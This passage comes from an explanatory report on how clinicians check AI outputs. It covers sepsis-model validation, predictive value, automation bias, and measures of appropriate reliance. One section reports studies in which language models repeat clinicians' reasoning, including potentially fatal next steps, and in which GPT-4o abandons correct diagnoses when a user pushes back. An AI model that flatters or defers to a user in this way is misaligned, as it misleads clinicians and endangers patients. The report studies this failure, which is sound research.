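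California has since limited delegation by law. According to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, legislation enacted in 2026 prohibits lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI. A lawyer who files a model's brief unread has clearly broken the rule, but one who changes a few sentences might argue that she did not "fully" hand the work over. AB 1979 likewise stops software from doing licensed clinical work alone, but it does not require a clinician to examine each output.

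It is much easier to prove that a lawyer cited an invented case than that a doctor checked a note badly. Court decisions are public, so a judge can find out in minutes whether a case exists. A lawyer signs the brief, and it stays on file. The other side's lawyers also have a strong reason to look, because exposing a false citation helps their client. A doctor's colleagues rarely go through a patient's note line by line looking for mistakes.

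The evidence about a clinical note is mostly private and may not last. If the practice has deleted the recording, the dispute depends on what the doctor and the patient remember. Even with a recording, experts may disagree about whether a missing detail belonged in the note. The patient may also have recovered, or got worse for some other reason, so a lawyer would struggle to show that the poor check caused any harm. The doctor's recorded approval doesn't show whether she read the note.

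The contrast is greatest when the cited case does not exist. If the case is real but the court did not decide what the lawyer claims, the judge has to read and interpret the decision, and the lawyer can often defend the citation as a fair argument. The legal system therefore enforces the easiest of Ashoo's three steps most strictly and, like medicine, has more trouble with the other two.

Hospitals could more easily examine how well clinicians check notes by comparing a random sample of approved notes with the recordings before deleting the recordings. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to keep auditing clinical documentation and to find out how long recordings and transcripts remain available for audit. Keeping them longer increases the risk to patients' privacy, so keeping a small sample for a short time seems a better compromise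 than keeping everything. Auditors would have to check the sample before the recordings are deleted, because afterwards they could tell whether a note is consistent with the rest of the patient's record but not whether it matches what the patient said.

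## What does it mean to place an output in context?

A doctor can confirm that a cited trial exists, or that a note matches the recording, and still not know what the output means for her patient. She also has to ask whether the developer built the system for patients like this one, how common the condition is where she works, what she knows that the system does not, and what the patient wants. Her answers can change how she should respond, even if the software has made no mistake.

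### Patients like this one

A model fitted to past patients may be less accurate for people who differ from those patients. The opinion article *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) gives the example of children's wrists. Growing bones have plates of cartilage near their ends, which look different from adult bone on an X-ray. Software trained on patients of mixed ages can therefore produce many false alarms on children's scans.

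The Epic sepsis model is a well-known case of a tool that did worse in a hospital than its developer's figures suggested. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

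According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but researchers found 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model flagged nearly a fifth of all inpatients and added little to what clinicians had already noticed.

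The gap arose partly because each side defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, several illnesses at once, or cancer. Beebe therefore had reason to suspect that an alert had not allowed for her patient's leukaemia, whichever model her hospital used.

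The first model also depended on what clinicians had already done. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how well it predicted sepsis before anyone had acted. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, reports that its accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, close to chance, on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the patient data reflected the clinicians' own suspicions. A doctor who ordered a culture because she suspected sepsis might then have taken the alert as confirmation, even though her order had helped to trigger it. Epic replied that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

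Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one formula, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the old version's at every site. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only predictions from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new version seems to depend less on their actions.

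The new version may perform slightly worse than these figures suggest. Clinicians could see its alerts, and an alert might have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers' definition of sepsis required. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by running the new version in nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing anyone the scores. They found an AUC of 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a blood test commonly used when sepsis is suspected.

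A practitioner therefore needs to know which version of the model her hospital runs and how the hospital has set it up. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Even with the second version, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the Michigan hospital and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If each hospital had set its alerts at its own score, a patient who scored 25 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in Georgia. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At the Michigan hospital, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that period, when the absence of an alert was not evidence that a patient did not have sepsis.

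A model may also predict a different event from the one the clinician cares about. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, the definition that many models learn to predict. An alert could therefore come before a patient meets Sepsis-3 and still be too late to help.

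### How common the condition is

Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it fires for 80% of patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90%, so it also fires for 10% of patients who do not. The share of alerts that are right, called the positive predictive value, depends on these two figures and on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

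The table applies the formula to two wards with 1,000 patients each.

| | Ward where 2% have the condition | Ward where 20% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 20 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 160 |
| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 67% |
| Share of patients without an alert who have the condition | 0.5% | 5.3% |

On the first ward, treating everyone with an alert would mean treating about six patients without the condition for every one who had it. A nurse there should usually examine the patient, repeat the measurements and look for another explanation before anyone starts treatment. On the second ward, two alerts in three are right, so it may make sense to call a doctor at once and start treatment while the tests are under way. The absence of an alert is also less reassuring on the second ward, where about one in 19 patients without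 one has the condition. A nurse who is worried about such a patient should not dismiss her concern because there was no alert.

Odds make the calculation easier at the bedside. This alert is eight times as likely to fire for a patient with the condition as for one without it (80% against 10%), so an alert multiplies the odds of the condition by eight. On the first ward, the odds rise from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14%. On the second, they rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 67%.

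Dutta and colleagues found almost the same contrast in real patients. Emergency nurses sort arrivals by urgency, and sepsis occurred in 1.8% of patients in the "urgent" group and 18.2% of the more serious "immediate" group. However, the model was worse at telling which patients had sepsis in the more serious group, where its AUC was 0.74 compared with 0.88. For predictions over the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Very ill patients often have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis.

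Lower specificity can cancel out the benefit of higher prevalence. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), but the positive predictive value was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). Specificity was 99.2% in the younger group and only 67.8% in the older. If it had been 99.2% in both, about 86% of the older patients with alerts would have had sepsis. The positive predictive value for younger patients is imprecise because only 54 of them had sepsis, but the fall in specificity is too large to ignore.

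As with errors in clinical notes, the result depends on what is counted. Across all ages, 14.5% of the patients whom the model flagged had sepsis, or about six false alarms for each correct one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to respond to each alert as it appears. Tuttle and colleagues found that sepsis followed within eight hours of about 4% of high scores, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. To judge how seriously to take an alert, a nurse needs the second figure, preferably for her own ward.

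### What the practitioner knows

A practitioner often has information that the system lacks, such as the dialysis catheter that Hart saw. This information can make her judgment more accurate, but it can also add noise if it changes her estimate without helping her tell sick patients from well ones.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists and 324 past patients. They showed the radiologists chest X-rays with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. Such facts can greatly affect the diagnosis. For example, a cloudy area in the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer if not. The researchers judged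 the radiologists' answers against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Some of this modest gain could reflect shared habits of interpretation, because the specialists who set the standard had seen the same history. But the experiment left out everything a clinician learns from meeting the patient, so it may understate the value of private information at the bedside.

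Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists did take the AI into account, moving their estimates 18% closer to its estimates when they could see them. This made them more accurate when they had been unsure, but less accurate when they had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and mistakenly treated its estimate as independent evidence when that estimate and their judgment both came largely from the same X-ray.

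The second mistake is easy to make with a sepsis alert. Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk at 20% because he has a fever and a fast pulse, and then the same two signs set off an alert. If she multiplies the odds by eight, she counts the same evidence twice and arrives at 67% when the true risk may be hardly more than 20%. She should ask which readings set off the alert and adjust her estimate only for those she had not considered. This is difficult when the software does not show them, as the Chicago clinicians complained.

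A fair test of private information is whether practitioners can tell apart patients whom the software scores alike. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among patients with similar AI estimates, radiologists who had not seen those estimates gave higher probabilities to the ones who had the condition. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction (2024)* reports a compatible result from a smaller set of radiologists reading chest X-rays. They were no better than leading algorithms on average, but they beat all eight algorithms on a large subset of patients when looking for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Neither result shows that overrides are usually right, because a practitioner can have useful information and still misuse it.

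### When a second opinion repeats the first

A doctor who shares her reasoning about a case with a language model may get some of it back as advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model suggested possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, from the case with an expert's reasoning, and from the case with misleading reasoning. The expert's list of diagnoses included the right one. The misleading version left it out and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose, many of them harmful. The researchers instructed the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

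The models still copied the expert a good deal. Without any clinician's input, they shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs, and after seeing the expert's list they did so in 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Expert input raised the models' chance of including the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, although they could achieve this simply by repeating the list. Misleading input lowered that chance by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

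The harmful next steps are more worrying. Clinicians graded 246 of them by how badly they could hurt the patient. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times, and on average a model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. The risk in a single conversation is lower, since the models repeated only 5.3% of those steps in more than half the runs. But a doctor who asks once cannot tell whether the answer repeats a harmful step, and the model presents the suggestion as its own analysis. If she proposed the step herself, she may believe a second opinion has confirmed it.

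Arguing with a model may not help a clinician find out whether its answer is right. GPT-4o switched every time a simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis after it had chosen a wrong one, but it also switched 97% of the time when it had chosen correctly and the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence of who was right. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length before answering accepted about 27% of correct arguments and 6% to 7% of wrong ones. Their agreement was better evidence that the clinician was right, but they also rejected most valid corrections.

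These were simulations with polished arguments, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers also did not measure whether doctors acted on the advice. Still, the findings suggest that a doctor should give the model the facts of the case and get its answer before telling it what she thinks. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for the models most likely to agree with the user. A match between the model's answer and her own list means more if she wrote the list first. In tests on three models, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

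### What the patient wants

Whether to act on a probability depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a decision-maker should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If failing to treat sepsis is ten times as bad as treating someone who does not have it, treatment is worthwhile when the odds of sepsis are better than 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. An alert that is right 14% of the time then justifies treatment if the nurse's examination leaves the probability unchanged.

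For another patient on the same ward, treatment itself may be dangerous. If a missed case would be only three times as bad as unnecessary treatment, the threshold rises to 25%, and the same alert no longer justifies treatment by itself. How bad each error is depends on the patient's values as well as on medical facts such as kidney failure. One man may accept a week in hospital to rule out a small risk, while another who is near the end of his life may want to avoid even a blood test.

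In the research on radiologists, the judgment of how serious each kind of error is belongs to the radiologist, who may fear a missed diagnosis more than the patient does. A practitioner who relies on her own judgment of this without asking the patient may therefore assess the probability correctly and still make the wrong choice. A patient can also refuse treatment that a correct alert supports. If the hospital's software records the refusal as an override, its statistics will wrongly show that the practitioner disagreed with the alert. A separate entry for "patient declined" would prevent that.

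### Telling context from habit and prejudice

One objection is that professionals can use "context" to justify anything. A doctor who dislikes the software can always say that his patient is different. A nurse who assumes that a loud patient is exaggerating may describe that assumption as clinical judgment.

Habit plays some part in whether professionals accept an output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans with software that checks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Male radiologists were six percentage points more likely to override the software than female radiologists. Differences between patients could explain these gaps only if some radiologists received very different scans from others. Over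 time, the share of flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%, which also suggests that familiarity with the software mattered.

Software can respond to irrelevant details too, so removing the practitioner's judgment would not remove prejudice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions to change their gender or tone while trying to keep the medical facts the same, then asked ten physicians and five language models whether each patient needed care. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original descriptions (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about ten points when the patient sounded more emotional. Two other models lost 13 to 14 points even in cases where the physicians' majority view did not change. Choosing those cases makes the physicians look steady almost by definition, but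 the results still show that the models changed their advice when most physicians saw no reason to.

A written reason can help to separate context from prejudice if it names a fact that someone else could check. A reviewer can compare "Walking and talking normally, pulse 78, fever began after this morning's vaccination" with the chart, but "Patient looks fine" is too vague to check. The note should also explain why the fact matters and whether the system had it. A pulse that the software has already taken into account is a weaker reason to reject its alert than a vaccination missing from its data. The practitioner should write the note before learning the outcome, since it is easy to find a good reason afterwards.

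A true and relevant reason can hide prejudice if the practitioner applies it selectively. Suppose a nurse dismisses alerts for women because they seem anxious, but calls a doctor for equally anxious men. Each note might look sensible by itself, so a reviewer would need to compare patients with similar readings, including those whose alerts the nurse accepted, to see whether the same facts led to the same response. Removing names and genders from the notes would help the reviewer judge the reasons without sharing the nurse's assumptions.

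Such a comparison requires records that show an individual practitioner's pattern of decisions. The WMA does not want employers to use these records for punishment, and the federal override bill would keep them largely private. If a hospital pooled the records and removed practitioners' names, it could see that staff on a ward dismissed women's alerts more often, but not whether one nurse was responsible or all of them were.

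## How often do practitioners catch a wrong output?

Practitioners have caught between about a sixth and about nine-tenths of the errors that researchers planted in the advice, depending on the practitioners' experience, the kind of error and the evidence that came with it. Most researchers use test cases like these because a hospital's override records show only which outputs its staff rejected. The records don't show how many wrong outputs staff accepted, because nobody knew at the time that those outputs were wrong.

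### Mammograms with false suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

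Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the algorithm's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that rated an image as more suspicious than it was, an error that could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

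Experience helped, but even the most experienced group correctly judged fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions may not have caused all of those mistakes, since the same radiologists misjudged nearly a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct one. The study compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

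An AI system can also mislead by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later study in which radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also gave these cases less visual attention, so they were failing to look rather than looking and then deferring to the AI.

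In a recent experiment, senior radiology residents handled wrong AI estimates much better than junior residents did. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Some estimates agreed with expert opinion, while others were wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with a sound estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

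The senior residents evidently recognised the wrong estimates, because they typically rated their confidence in them at 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the juniors. But their task was easier than reading a mammogram, because they worked from written descriptions of the images and only had to notice that a description did not fit the risk estimate. Each group also had only ten residents. The results suggest that training protects doctors best against wrong estimates when the evidence is already in words and the error is large.

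### Diagnosing with a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

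Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

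These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the six cases were equally hard and this group also scored 90.5% on the cases with sound advice, it must have scored about 62% on those with wrong advice to average 76.1% overall. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may have been larger still.

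The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not prevent automation bias. Ashoo takes it as evidence that the training made no difference, but it cannot show that because every participant was trained. It also does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because the comparison group received error-free AI advice.

Doctors who agree with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake by themselves. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The suggestions were hidden from the doctor in some consultations, so that the researchers could compare them with what the doctor decided unaided.

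When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they could not. On those figures, seeing the suggestion added about 17 percentage points, and most of the matching errors would have happened anyway. The difference was not statistically significant, so the true effect could be larger, smaller or absent. With the assistant's help, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

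### False statements and missing facts

Finding one false statement in a page of sound text is different from choosing a diagnosis. A doctor who favours another diagnosis can see that she disagrees with the system, but she may not already have an opinion about the subject of an invented detail.

Ashoo describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, published in September 2026, that tested whether junior clinicians could identify invented statements in medical information from GPT-4o. In simulated encounters, the clinicians detected 15.8% of the invented statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Ashoo notes that the results may not apply to experienced doctors, but if junior staff check most of a hospital's AI-written text, their detection rate is the one that matters there.

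Missing facts are hard to notice too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-written notes without the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. In other studies people caught more, but the tasks were easier.

Some older evidence is much more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. One likely reason for the contrast is that speech recognition tends to get words wrong, which can turn a sentence into nonsense. A language model's sentences usually make sense even when they are false, so a reader can no longer rely on odd wording to find mistakes.

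Clinicians who use AI-drafted replies to patients seem to avoid many of the faulty ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in real drafts. It found 0.69 errors per draft overall and 0.27, or about one error for every four drafts, in those that clinicians chose to use. Clinicians may not have spotted every error they avoided, since a draft with a factual mistake may also be badly written or fail to address the patient's question. The researchers had expected clinicians to avoid drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtler errors of clinical reasoning.

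### When the advice comes with reasons

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of explanations on 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group of 37 had no explanations, another had correct AI-generated explanations, and a third had plausible but misleading ones.

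In *Study* (Solan, 2026), students scored 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

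A score of 21% is close to chance on questions with five options, so these students had little knowledge to check an explanation against. The other scores are harder to account for. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation supported, so students chose that option about 64% of the time. Yet students with correct explanations chose the right answer only 23% of the time. If students tend to believe explanations, the correct ones should have helped far more.

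*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fluent, ready-made answers may leave students with shallower knowledge. That would not explain why the students in the trial followed the wrong explanations so readily. The trial is therefore good evidence that plausible reasoning can lead a novice to a wrong answer, but it only weakly supports the idea that correct explanations are useless.

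In a larger experiment, correct explanations did help. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing questions each, with advice from GPT-4o. The errors were the model's own, and it was right 73.4% of the time. The students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions without its advice. Some students saw only the model's recommendation, and others also saw its reasons.

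The model's explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when its recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the model was right nearly three times in four, the net gain was about 3.3 points. Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who were knowledgeable but appropriately unsure of themselves, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. These students would probably have caught more of the errors if the model had given only its recommendation.

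Khanna and colleagues argue that people read a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right. This works reasonably well with a colleague, who may hesitate when unsure, but a language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Showing the model's uncertainty did not solve the problem. When the advice was wrong, students given explanations did 3.1 points worse if the model made a single recommendation and 6.6 points worse if it gave percentages for its top two choices. A student who saw "70%" might have stayed doubtful, but a persuasive paragraph beside it seems to have removed that doubt.

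### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A practitioner who accepts everything will never miss good advice, and one who rejects everything will never follow bad advice. An average accuracy score cannot separate these habits from real judgment. Researchers therefore measure two things, both restricted to cases in which the practitioner first answered alone and the system's advice could have changed the outcome:

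relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the system's right answer ÷ all cases where the practitioner was wrong and the system right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the practitioner was right and the system wrong

Someone who always accepts the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A perfect judge would score 100% on both.

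*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which produced 736 decisions in total. The doctors first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a program that searches medical texts and has a language model answer from the passages it finds. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own.

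The published counts make it possible to work out what happened in every combination of right and wrong answers.

| Before the doctor saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |
| Both right | 473 | 467 (98.7%) |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

The first row gives the relative AI reliance and the second the relative self-reliance. The doctors used some judgment, since they neither accepted nor rejected everything. But they did not adopt about a third of the useful corrections, and they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

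Overall, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question a second time. CORA had agreed with the doctor's original, correct answer in six of the 23 cases, so wrong advice did not cause those errors.

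The 64.6% can overstate how well doctors catch errors, because it covers only those who already knew the right answer. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of them (34%). Doctors who started with a wrong answer never reached the right one when CORA was wrong too. A patient would care about the 34%, but someone designing the tool would also want the 64.6%, because it isolates the harm of wrong outputs that lead doctors to abandon a correct answer.

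### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The doctors in this experiment read the evidence and judged whether it supported the answer, as guidance commonly asks them to do. Their judgments were generally informative. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most of the doctors who rated the question thought that at least one citation supported its answer, compared with 65.8% on the other questions.

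The doctors also acted on their judgments about the citations. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, she adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if she thought a citation supported it, but in only 17 of 50 (34%) if she did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, she kept her own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if she saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if she thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

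Chanda and colleagues think that doctors can mistake a relevant passage for one that proves the answer. This is a failure at the second of Ashoo's steps, interpreting the source correctly. A citation can therefore do more harm than no citation if it leads a doctor to believe she has checked the answer when she has only confirmed that the source is on the same topic.

The most striking figure, 35%, is based on very few cases. If two more doctors had kept their answers, it would have been 43%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The difference between 35% and 92% is too large to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

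Its cause is also uncertain. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged its citations more generously. The researchers told participants to rate the support separately from their belief in the answer, but people may not be able to do that reliably. To find out whether a seemingly supportive citation causes doctors to give in, researchers would have to randomly assign good, irrelevant and missing citations to right and wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

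### How many errors are left

The number of wrong outputs that get past a practitioner depends on how many the system produces and how many she misses:

remaining errors = error rate × share missed

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where staff could request advice from GPT-4o during consultations between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without being doctors. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and judged that the advice contained something potentially harmful in 115, or 7.8%. The clinician appeared to have adopted the harmful part fully in 25 of those cases and partly in 42, a total of 58%. So about 4.6% of the reviewed consultations (7.8% × 58%) appeared to end with potentially harmful advice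 in the final record.

In the other 48 cases the clinician did not act on the harmful advice, but may not have recognised it as harmful. Clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all the consultations, but they left alone only 42% of the harmful advice. These figures are therefore no evidence that they could tell harmful advice from good, although some of the advice may have matched what they already planned to do. The model also helped to reduce a risk in 118 of the 547 consultations where the reviewers had found a safety concern in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed by the advice.

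A better system can leave fewer errors even if practitioners become worse at catching them. Suppose an older AI scribe makes an important error in 20 of every 100 notes, and doctors miss half of these. Ten faulty notes get into the record. A newer scribe makes an important error in only 5 of every 100 notes, but the errors are so plausible that doctors miss four out of five, so four faulty notes get into the record. Patients are safer, although a doctor who checks 100 notes now catches one error instead of ten.

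In this example, a new scribe with an error rate below 10% would leave fewer faulty notes than the old one, even if doctors caught none of its errors. Above 10%, the result depends on how many errors doctors catch. If the new scribe made errors in 12 out of 100 notes and doctors missed 90% of them, nearly 11 faulty notes would remain, slightly more than before. A fall in the catch rate is therefore a reason to check how many faulty notes remain, but it doesn't prove that patients are worse off.

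The sum gives every error equal weight, but ten misspelled names may matter less than four wrong doses. If the newer scribe's remaining errors are the dangerous ones, a hospital needs to weight each kind of error by the harm it does before adding them up.

The rate at which practitioners catch wrong outputs also leaves out the errors they make when the system is right. In the experiment with CORA, 12.5% of the program's answers were wrong, and the doctors failed to reach the right answer in 66% of those cases, or 8.3% of all decisions. In another 9.1% of decisions, CORA was right but the doctor's final answer was wrong, nearly always because the doctor had kept their own wrong answer. In total, 17.4% of final answers were wrong, and just over half of those came after correct advice from CORA. If the doctors had accepted every answer from CORA, only 12.5% would have been wrong. But these were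 exam questions, so the doctors had no patient in front of them and could not notice anything that CORA had missed.

### From test cases to daily work

Errors are usually far more common in experiments that plant them than in daily practice. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms, and the physicians in Pakistan who were given faulty advice received it in half of their cases. If a system is wrong once in 200 outputs and a doctor sees 20 outputs a day, she will meet an error about once every ten working days. After two weeks of sound advice, she may check less carefully than someone who has just seen two mistakes in an hour. In this respect, the experiments may overstate the share of errors that doctors catch at work.

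In other respects, experiments may understate how often practitioners catch wrong outputs. Chanda and colleagues told their participants not to consult textbooks or colleagues, and someone reading a written case can't examine the patient. Hart noticed the dialysis catheter himself, but a test question would have had to mention it. Participants in an experiment also know that nobody will be harmed if they are wrong.

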